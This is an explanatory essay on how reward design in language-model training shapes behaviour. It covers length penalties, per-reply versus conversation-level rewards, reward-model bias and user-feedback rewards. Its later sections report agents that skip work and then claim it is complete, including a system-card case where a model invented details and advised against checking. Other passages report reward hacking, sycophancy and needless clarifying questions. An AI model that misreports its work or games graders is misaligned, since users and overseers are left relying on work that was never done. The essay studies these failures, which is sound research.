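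Wang and colleagues propose a reward that counts conciseness only when the answer is right:

reward = accuracy × [1 + α · c · (s + d)]

Here c is a conciseness score from a separate reward model, which accounts for repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length. The term s shrinks during training. The term d rises with the share of the group's answers that are correct, so conciseness gets more weight on easy questions.

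On Qwen2.5-7B, this reward cut the average length from 745 tokens to 597, and accuracy rose from 39.3% to 42.5%. The paper's figure of 8.1% is the relative increase. Most of the gain comes from AMC-23, a set of 40 problems on which the model solved 22 instead of 17, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about two points. The evidence that length fell without a collapse in accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that accuracy improved. Replacing the condition on correctness with an ordinary weighted sum lowered the outcome reward on the validation questions by 9.8%.

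### Waiting until the model can solve the task

Restricting the length penalty to correct answers may not prevent a loss of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared several length rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with two to eight characters. With Arora and Zanette's formula, which gives wrong answers no reward, accuracy was 11 points lower than when training without a length reward.

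They blame the penalty's timing. Early in training, a model may have to write at length to find a method that works. If the penalty applies from the start, it favours whatever short answers happen to be right, and the model samples fewer of the long attempts it could learn from. When they applied Kimi's length reward from the first step, answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. Kimi's developers had noticed the harm and added the reward only in a later stage of training.

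The alternative from Yuan and colleagues sets three conditions:

- The answer must be correct.
- It must be more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct answer in its group (200 for the puzzles).
- The current batch's accuracy must be within a set margin of the best so far (5 percentage points for the puzzles).

A correct answer whose length is within the tolerance earns a fixed bonus of 0.5. A longer correct answer earns λ from the Kimi formula, calculated over correct answers only. If the correct answers range from 400 to 1,200 tokens, a 400-token answer and a 600-token answer both earn 0.5, an 800-token answer earns 0, and a 1,200-token answer loses 0.5. Cutting a 600-token answer to 400 therefore earns no extra reward. When accuracy drops, the length term switches off until accuracy recovers.

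| Reward | Accuracy on puzzles | Average tokens during training | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Arora and Zanette's formula | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| Kimi reward, added in a later stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Three conditions | 93% | 889 | 535 |

The delayed Kimi reward also avoided the loss in accuracy, but it came too late to reduce the compute used in the first stage of training. The 14-point gain in the last row seems specific to the puzzles. In three sets of maths experiments, the three conditions reduced length during training by 33%, 11% and 21%, and average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.7 points.

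Further tests on the puzzles support the second and third conditions. With no tolerance, answers were shortest and accuracy fell. Tolerances of 100 to 300 tokens worked about equally well. Loosening the third condition until the penalty almost always applied also shortened answers and could reduce accuracy.

Arora and Zanette's formula performs poorly only in some set-ups. In one of the maths experiments by Yuan and colleagues, average accuracy was 35.5% with the formula and 47.2% with no length reward. Ling and colleagues used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy on all three of their benchmarks was higher than before training. The two baselines differ, and both teams were testing the formula as a rival to their own method. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the model could already reason well before the penalised training began, and its accuracy on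 AIME held up, which fits the explanation about timing.

All these methods need a reliable check of correctness, and Yuan and colleagues limit theirs to tasks that have one, such as maths and logic. For a report or a program, a check may cover only part of the task. An incomplete answer could then pass as correct and, because it is shorter, become the standard against which complete answers are scored.

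### Penalties and difficulty

A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward most for questions that need long answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose γ is 0.0002 and the model gets a question right in two of eight attempts. If the correct answers take 1,000 tokens, each gets a reward of 0.8, the group's average is 0.2, and each correct answer's advantage over that average is 0.6. If they take 4,000 tokens, each gets 0.2, the average is 0.05, and the advantage is 0.15. Without the penalty, the advantage would be 0.75 in both cases. A correct answer longer than 5,000 tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong one.

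Peng and colleagues trace part of this to what they call a diluted baseline. Subtracting the group's average compares each answer's length with an average in which wrong answers count as zero tokens long. In the second case, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens is measured against 1,000 instead of 4,000, so it looks far too long even though it is typical of the correct answers. (These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would undo much of the effect as long as the rewards stay positive.)

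Their remedy compares correct answers only with one another and multiplies the length term by the share of attempts that succeeded. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the penalty applies at an eighth of its full strength. They trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, then tested it on problems ranging from grade-school maths (GSM8K) to AIME.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
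|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Fixed penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Penalty scaled by success rate | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The scaled penalty did better than the fixed one on both sets. The fixed penalty lowered the score by nine points on GSM8K, the easier set, but by less than two on AIME, or about half a problem out of 30. This doesn't fit the claim that a fixed penalty does most harm on hard problems. The fixed penalty shortened answers by 78% on GSM8K and by only 9% on AIME, so the model seems to have lost more on GSM8K because it cut those answers too far.

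Ling and colleagues use length itself as a sign of difficulty. A correct answer earns

1 + a/length^g

where a and g are constants. With a = 4 and g = 0.5, an answer of 300 tokens earns 1.231 and one of 600 earns 1.163. At 7,000 and 10,000 tokens, the rewards are 1.048 and 1.040. The extra 300 tokens on the short answer therefore cost about nine times as much reward as the extra 3,000 on the long one. Arora and Zanette's formula standardises lengths within each group, so it can't tell these two cases apart.

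They used only GSM8K to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, the model scored 54.7% before training, 55.7% after training with Ling's reward and 48.7% with Arora and Zanette's. Ling's reward also cut its token use on AIME by 29%. On the easier GSM8K questions, both rewards cut answers from about 1,600 tokens to just over 200, but accuracy again fell, from 92.6% to 90.1% with Ling's reward and to 89.2% with Arora and Zanette's.

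### The questions on which length matters

Methods that relax the length penalty on hard questions assume that extra reasoning helps on those questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this by sampling 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models. It sorted the questions by how often the model was right and compared the accuracy of shorter and longer answers to the same question.

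Answer length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and fell for much shorter or much longer answers. On easier questions accuracy stayed high at almost any length, and on harder ones it stayed low.

Some of this pattern follows from how the questions were sorted. The smallest model solved 950 of the 1,129 easy GSM8K questions in all 64 attempts, so accuracy on those can't vary with length. A long wrong answer may also be long because the model was already having trouble with the question, in which case cutting it short wouldn't have helped.

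He and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by training the models to change length. They subtracted length divided by maximum length from the outcome reward in some runs and added it in others. Shorter reasoning made little difference on the hardest questions and slightly reduced accuracy on the easiest. It improved accuracy on many partly solvable questions, apparently because the longer answers had gone on to overturn a correct line of reasoning. Longer reasoning helped on some questions and hurt on others. Because shorter reasoning can improve a model's work, a drop in tokens alone doesn't prove lower effort in any sense that matters to the user.

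Training with the penalty was still unstable for the two smaller models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed to very short answers after about 35 steps. In the 4-billion-parameter model, length fell at first and then rose again. Its correct answers kept getting shorter, but its wrong ones remained much longer, and more and more responses never reached a usable final answer. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed fairly stable. The penalty applies to wrong answers too, so a model has no reason to keep the steps that were leading towards a solution.

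He and colleagues decide separately for each question whether to reward or penalise length, rather than using a fixed rule about difficulty. They sort 16 sampled answers by length and compare the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. For example, if six of the eight shorter answers are right but only three of the eight longer ones are, the reward penalises length on that question. If the longer half is more accurate, the reward favours length, and if the halves tie, length doesn't affect the reward. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored an average of 57.4% with 6,907 tokens across four benchmarks, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens for a plain outcome reward.

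Two methods that adjust the penalty by difficulty had mixed results in the same tests. One scored 54.9% with 7,389 tokens, slightly better than the plain reward. The other scored 44.1%, well below the model's 52.7% before training. The direction signal is also noisy. When the researchers recalculated it from only 8 of the 16 answers, it matched the full sample's direction about 74% of the time on questions where the full sample favored one direction.

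### Drift to the simplest rewarded format

Models can also learn to leave out reasoning when the reward doesn't depend on length. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on maths, code and logic. A strict reward required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between special tags. A looser reward also accepted an answer with no reasoning.

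With the looser reward, every run ended with the model answering without reasoning, and accuracy was lower than under the strict reward in 21 of the 24 published comparisons across models and tasks. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 92.4% under the strict reward and 85.5% under the looser one, and Gemma-3-12B scored 94.6% and 86.4%. Models trained with the looser reward could earn the format reward without reasoning, although they gained nothing from brevity itself.

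Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether a larger reward would protect the fuller format. They defined three formats, each including the one before: a boxed answer, a boxed answer inside answer tags, and the full version with reasoning. With equal rewards, the models learned the formats in that order. In the next experiment, the full version earned four times as much as the simplest and twice as much as the middle one. The models still learned the simplest first and made little progress on the other two for the first 150 to 200 steps.

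According to the abstract, the collapse persists even when the fuller format earns up to four times as much. The learning curves support a weaker claim, because the larger reward did work after a delay, when the two fuller formats rose together. When the formats were mutually exclusive, the models settled on the simplest and stayed with it, but all three formats earned the same reward in that experiment.

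A difference in success rates alone could produce this order. Suppose a model initially gets the simple format right 90% of the time and the full one 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 4, the simple format earns 0.9 on average and the full one earns 0.4. The full format becomes the better choice once its success rate passes 22.5%. But if the model has stopped trying the full format by then, it will get no reward signal showing this, much as a model that always says "I don't know" gets none showing that its answers have improved.

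The KL penalty affects how readily a model makes this shift. Sanyal and colleagues compared two runs with the looser reward. At β = 0.1, the model moved far from its starting point and switched to the short format. At β = 0.3, it stayed closer, kept writing longer answers and earned less reward. A stronger KL penalty may therefore preserve reasoning that the reward alone would not. But the comparison covered only about 250 steps, and in another run answer length didn't drop until around step 600, so the model with the stronger penalty may just have needed more time.

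## Rewarding each reply on its own

Length penalties discourage long replies, but a reward can also cause problems by covering too little of the conversation. A per-response reward, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, doesn't measure whether the user had to ask again, whether the answer worked when they tried it, or whether they stopped because the job was done or because they gave up.

### Asking, guessing and splitting

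Suppose a user asks for a cover letter but doesn't mention the job. The assistant can guess and write a generic letter, which scores 0.6, or it can ask about the job. The question scores only 0.3 because it contains no letter, but the user's answer lets the assistant write one that scores 0.95. Training therefore reinforces guessing if it scores the first reply, and asking if it scores the final letter.

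Adding up the scores of all the replies also favours asking the question, which leads to a total of 1.25, but it rewards the assistant for splitting a letter into parts. If another user does name the job, the assistant could earn 0.95 by writing the complete letter at once, or 1.5 by delivering it in three partial replies worth 0.5 each. The table compares five ways of scoring these conversations, assuming that the three parts together are as good as the complete letter.

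| What training scores | Guess | Question, then letter | Complete letter at once | Letter in three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Sum of all replies | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Average of all replies | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Final result | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Final result, minus 0.1 per reply | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Averaging the rewards removes the gain from splitting but barely favours the question over the guess. Subtracting a small penalty for each reply gets both comparisons right, but if the penalty were above 0.35, the guess would again score higher than the question.

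The table also assumes that the conversation ends after the guess. In practice, the user might read the generic letter, name the job and then get the letter worth 0.95. The rewards for the two replies would add up to 1.55, more than if the assistant had asked first, even though the user had to read a useless letter. A penalty per reply doesn't help because both conversations take two replies. The reward also has to account for the text the user must read.

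No published experiment seems to have observed an assistant splitting its work to collect more reward, so this is only a prediction from the arithmetic. Ordinary per-response training does little to encourage splitting, because it compares replies to the same prompt, and a partial letter scores 0.5 against 0.95 for a complete one. The incentive appears only when training adds scores across replies, which several recent designs avoid. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) averages the ratings over the conversation, and *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) rewards task success and subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages.

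*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the closest observed behaviour, in a model trained to write critiques and rewarded partly for how closely they matched human ones. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised that part of the reward while the reward for the outcome fell. A model can therefore learn to be rewarded several times for the same work, although this one did so within a single response rather than over a conversation.

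### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, developed a way to reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. After each candidate reply, the two models continue the conversation for a few turns, and the method scores the whole exchange. The reply's reward is the average of this score over the simulated continuations:

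score = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The middle term subtracts up to one point for the text the user has to read and write, so a useless first draft lowers the reward. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: writing a document for a simulated user that resembles an article from the website Medium, solving programming problems, and solving hard competition maths problems. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM that learned from pairs of better and worse replies during training.

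| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the original article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. In absolute terms, the gains are 2 to 4 points on tasks that the model still usually fails. The 46.3% gain in interactivity is weaker evidence, because a similar rating was part of the reward.

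A comparison of rewards on the document task supports the central idea more directly. Rewards that took the next one to three turns into account led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than rewards based only on the immediate reply, even when the latter included the same terms for success, length and interactivity.

In one programming example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's function also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences. The original model's reply was rated higher for immediate helpfulness because it looked more complete. Scored individually for task success, both replies got zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no program. CollabLLM's question scored much higher only when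 the reward included later turns.

The training also made the model ask needless questions more often. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. An assistant that asks a needless question instead of doing work it could do delays the answer and under-serves the user.

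Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The share of participants who rated their document as very good rose from 39.3% to 56.9%. Some CollabLLM users complained that it asked for information they had already given, while users of the original model complained that it agreed with nearly everything.

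### Simulated users and real ones

A conversation-level reward can teach an assistant the wrong behavior if the simulated user doesn't act like a real person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was trained on people's messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two AI judges scored each complete conversation.

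In one study, 283 participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on human messages 58.1% of the time over the untrained one and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing simulator. Using a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant on an automated benchmark, but using a larger simulator trained on human messages did.

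Role-playing models are more cooperative and predictable than people. They also rarely end a conversation, so an assistant trained with one learns little about when a real user would give up. CollabLLM used a role-playing simulator, yet its user study found a benefit. Suh and colleagues' result makes gains from such simulators less certain, but it doesn't refute CollabLLM's finding, because they used a different model and reward. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also treats the simulator as a weak point and calibrates it before training an assistant.

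### Length bias

A reward model has a length bias if it scores equally good answers differently because of their length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites Singhal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they help. Longer answers often contain more of what people want, so a reward model trained on people's choices can learn to use length as a sign of quality.

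This can produce an answer that is both wordy and incomplete. The earlier request was for a script with a log, a test and an explanation. If a reward model gives one point for each of these four parts and half a point for every 100 words, a complete 200-word answer scores 5, but a 500-word answer without the test scores 5.5. Padding an explanation is also easier than writing a working test, so the model will probably produce the padded answer more often and training will reinforce it.

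*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways developers have tried to correct the bias: balancing training data by length, explicitly penalizing length, and using a method called ODIN, which splits the reward into separate parts for quality and length, then discards the length part. Averaging several reward models has limited benefit because they often share the same errors.

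Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths. For each question, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one, then with a wordy version of the same correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the short wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. An assistant trained with such a reward model could learn to be terse even if its developer never added a length penalty.

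Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of bias by changing the reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the average activation for concise correct answers from the average for wordy ones to get a direction associated with length. Removing each activation's component along this direction narrowed the gap without reducing the reward model's accuracy on concise answers.

A correction that works on a fixed set of answers may still have side effects in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general requests while deducting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. The penalties shortened the answers, but they also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence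 and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

The reward model in that experiment was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when the same answers came with an expression of doubt. A plausible explanation is that once longer replies no longer scored higher, the model being trained could still raise its score by sounding sure.

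Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers true quality. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included the evidence needed to make this distinction. They recommend testing the answers a model writes after training, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length.

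Scoring more of the conversation doesn't remove such biases either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for counselling and for creative writing. The scores from the reward models kept rising, but the model's score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, and its score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Training over several turns with a simulated user didn't prevent the problem. When another model looked for overused habits during training and added a penalty for each, the final scores rose to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing.

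### User reactions as a reward

Developers can also replace or supplement paid raters with users' reactions. Users know better than raters what they wanted, but a quick reaction to one reply still doesn't reflect what happens later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

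Most of OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The company called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, including some to memory, so the account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The episode is mainly about flattery, which becomes under-service when, for example, a user asks for criticism of a plan and gets praise that leaves out the flaws.

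An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user reactions much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which Meta AI replies would receive a Love reaction (a heart). They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant that differed only in how much this prediction counted towards the reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

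| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye too soon. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on Love reactions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. Many of these questions were probably polite offers of more help, so losing them may not have hurt users, but saying goodbye too soon clearly gives users less than they wanted.

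This is the opposite of splitting a job to prolong the conversation. It is also good evidence that a reward can cause under-service, because the versions were otherwise trained identically. Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that helpfulness and safety did not decline while Love reactions rose by as much as 28%, but the version with that increase had the 16% fall in helpfulness. The helpfulness score came from a reward model, so it isn't a direct measure of harm to users. The increase in Love reactions was small in absolute terms, since only about one message in a thousand received one to begin with.

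Reply length hardly changed, because Han and colleagues had made sure their Love predictor depended little on length. The predictor sometimes scored justified refusals low, since users rarely reward a refusal. Using user reactions as a reward could therefore reduce over-refusal but make the assistant somewhat less safe.

Signals from later in a user's experience might avoid some of these problems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from a reply. Lambert discusses signals from users' behaviour, such as regenerating an answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. These are easy to collect but can be ambiguous, since a user may close the tab because the answer solved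 the problem or because it was hopeless.

### Why developers still score single replies

Per-response rewards need much less data and computing power than conversation-level rewards. A developer can turn a recorded conversation with five user messages into five training examples, in each of which the model writes the next reply. A conversation-level reward needs either new conversations with people or a simulator that continues the conversation after each candidate reply. Wu and colleagues limited the extra computation by looking only a few turns ahead, and found that two turns gave a good balance between computation and benefit.

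Scores for single replies are also less noisy. Suppose a better first reply raises the chance that the conversation succeeds from 50% to 60%. The outcome also depends on what the user says next and on later replies, so a researcher would need about 200 conversations with each version of the first reply to see a difference of two standard errors. A rater who compares the two replies directly may notice the difference immediately.

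Per-response training can also work well. Suh and colleagues trained another copy of their assistant on single replies to real WildChat conversations, with the same judges and training algorithm. On WildBench, a set of real requests, it beat every assistant trained with a role-playing simulator and tied with the one trained with the more realistic simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench favours per-response training because it tests only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so a good clarifying question can't lead to a better answer later. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on single replies.

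Rewarding each reply separately also makes it clear which replies deserve credit. If a conversation of five replies succeeds, a single reward at the end raises the probability of all five, including any pointless questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) instead gives each question its own reward. This reward combines an estimate of how well the conversation will turn out from that point with a capped bonus for the information just gained. A question that yields no information gets no bonus and a fixed penalty for wasting a turn.

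Other designs also combine the two levels. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards complete conversations but adds coaching notes on individual replies, based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) learns a separate reward for each turn. In a maths-tutoring example, the first reply, which cleared up an ambiguity, consistently received the most credit after the first 20 training steps. Rewards for individual tokens in the same example fluctuated between steps, so scoring smaller pieces doesn't always make the credit clearer.

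## Agents that stop early and report the work finished

An agent is an assistant that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running programs, often with nobody watching. At the end it writes a report, and the user may read little else. If the agent reports the task as complete after skipping a requirement, leaving placeholder code or stopping halfway, the user may rely on work that was never done.

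In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described such a case in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The model's plan listed the changes and the need to test them. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or do any testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

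Some agents stop much sooner. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was given a research project and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and its last message ended with "Ready for your next instruction".

### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model acts to appear to have done well. In his experience, Opus 4.5 regularly left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and then claimed to have finished them. It listed many accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what was missing. In another case, a script for setting up new machines returned errors, but the model reported only that the task was done.

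He found the behaviour worst on large or difficult tasks that fall outside ordinary software engineering and that a program can't easily check. Within a task, the models tended to skip the trickier parts, where an omission was harder to notice. They also stopped more often after filling much of their context window, the amount of text they can take into account at once. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, and its problems tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000.

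Greenblatt mostly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. He suspects this grading rewarded models for leaving out parts they might visibly fail on and for not mentioning the omission. A length penalty would give models another reason to stop early, as would a training set-up that cuts off any run that exceeds the context window. If failed tests lowered the reward, models may also have learned to write narrow tests that were sure to pass and to avoid testing the whole program.

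Greenblatt relied mostly on his own work with two Claude models, and none of his evidence comes from an experiment on training. He describes his explanations as guesses. He gives models unusually hard tasks with little supervision, which probably makes the problem more common. He also says that many of his examples could partly reflect a lack of ability. The model quickly admitted that it had not converted the program, which shows that it could check its work, but not that it had noticed the omission when it wrote the report.

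### Replies from people who find the models well-intentioned

The most substantial reply in the forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* came from an AI company employee who calls current models "pretty aligned". The employee accepted Greenblatt's description, and now thinks the behaviour is more common than they did before reading it, but attributes it to simple habits from training. On this view, current models don't plot against their overseers or seek power, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with most of this, and the two differ mainly over how worrying the behaviour is. Another commenter thought Greenblatt had been too generous, because a model trying its hardest to do whatever training would have rewarded would behave the same way.

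Another commenter described a clear case of under-service, in which Opus 4.6 would identify the right fix for a design problem, dismiss it as too much work and write a quick patch instead. When told to remove the patch, it made the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken. A different commenter found that Opus 4.7, released days after the post, was better at finishing whole tasks. In a later copy of the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a user said the problem was much worse in Claude than in OpenAI's GPT models, where it varied from release to release, but nobody in the discussion had counted cases.

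### Ten requirements, six of them tested

One commenter summarised the mechanism behind Greenblatt's explanation by saying that if the grader can tell good work from work that only looks good, training can favour the good work. Suppose a programming task has ten requirements and the grader tests six. A run earns a reward of 1 if all six pass and 0 otherwise. Meeting the other four earns no credit, like the log in the earlier script example.

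When tests cover only some of a task's requirements, a token limit can train an agent to skip the rest. Suppose a task has ten requirements, six of them tested, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for passing all six tests and 0 otherwise. The limit is 100,000 tokens and each requirement takes 8,000. Meeting all ten leaves 20,000 tokens for finding and fixing mistakes, while meeting only the tested six leaves 52,000. If the extra checking raises the chance of passing from 60% to 80%, the incomplete runs get a higher average reward. In group-relative training with equal numbers of both kinds of run, the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so complete runs get an average advantage of −0.22 and incomplete ones +0.22. Training therefore makes work on the four untested requirements less common.

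This can happen only if the model can predict what the grader tests. An agent that skipped four requirements at random would have one chance in 210 of skipping exactly the untested four. But over thousands of tasks it could learn that graders usually test what a function returns and seldom test the documentation or whether the parts of the program work together. This would explain why Greenblatt's models skipped the parts that are hardest to check.

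A grader that checks only some of the requirements explains missing work better than it explains false reports, because a program that runs tests doesn't read the agent's report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest two ways training could produce false reports. A person or an AI judge who can't check everything may score a claim that all ten requirements are met above an admission that four are missing. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have penalised a false claim, and the fault would appear only on longer tasks.

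Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation. For early stopping itself, they cite controlled studies in which training on short runs led agents to stop early even when they had room to continue. These studies are better evidence than anecdotes that training can cause the behaviour.

None of these mechanisms requires an intent to deceive. A model with that intent would have a reason to keep up the story under questioning, whereas a model with a trained habit may report the task finished and then answer a direct question correctly, as Opus 4.5 did. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed to a less reassuring case in an Anthropic system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. Claude Mythos Preview had not started part of a task, and when the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and advised against checking. The card describes a mixture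 of versions of that model, and Anthropic reported no clear cases of such concealment in the final version.

### Why training might teach agents never to give up

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 post, describes how training can have the opposite effect and teach agents to keep going when they are stuck. Suppose an agent in training has tried every legitimate way of fixing a program. In real use, it could tell the user that it was stuck. But many training environments may include no user, so admitting defeat earns no reward, while another attempt, or a trick that fools the grader, might earn some.

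Developers can add training tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to fix code that doesn't exist. But an agent discovers within a minute that the code is missing. If training includes no tasks that turn out to be impossible only after ten million tokens of work, the agent may learn that giving up is rewarded early in a run but not later. The post also argues that many companies and contractors build training environments, and that their simulated users probably reward different things. For example, one may want the agent to ask about a small change, while another may want it to go ahead. If the agent can't find a consistent rule for when to return to the user, carrying on with the task is the safest policy.

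The post's author calls the account speculative and has no direct evidence that the simulated users are inconsistent. The author wrote it to explain why models fool graders, but it also predicts that agents will often work for too long on ordinary tasks. Coding agents "solve early but stop late", according to the subtitle of *Termination Lag* (2026), which measures how early in a run a correct fix first appears. The paper also cites evidence that an agent's later edits can destroy a correct fix.

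### When each effect should dominate

Both arguments depend on an honest report of unfinished work earning little or no reward. An agent with unfinished work has three options. It can submit the work as complete, which the grader accepts with probability s. It can continue, which leads to acceptance with probability g but lowers its expected reward by c through length penalties or the risk of running out of tokens. Or it can report that the work is unfinished and receive a reward of h. Training favours whichever of s, g − c and h is largest.

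| Situation | Submit as complete | Continue | Honest report | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test still failing, no reward for honesty | 0 | 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 | 0 | Continuing |
| Partial grader, tested parts done, no reward for honesty | 0.70 | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 | 0 | Submitting |
| Strict test still failing, honesty earns 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Honest report |
| Partial grader, tested parts done, honesty earns 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | Submitting |

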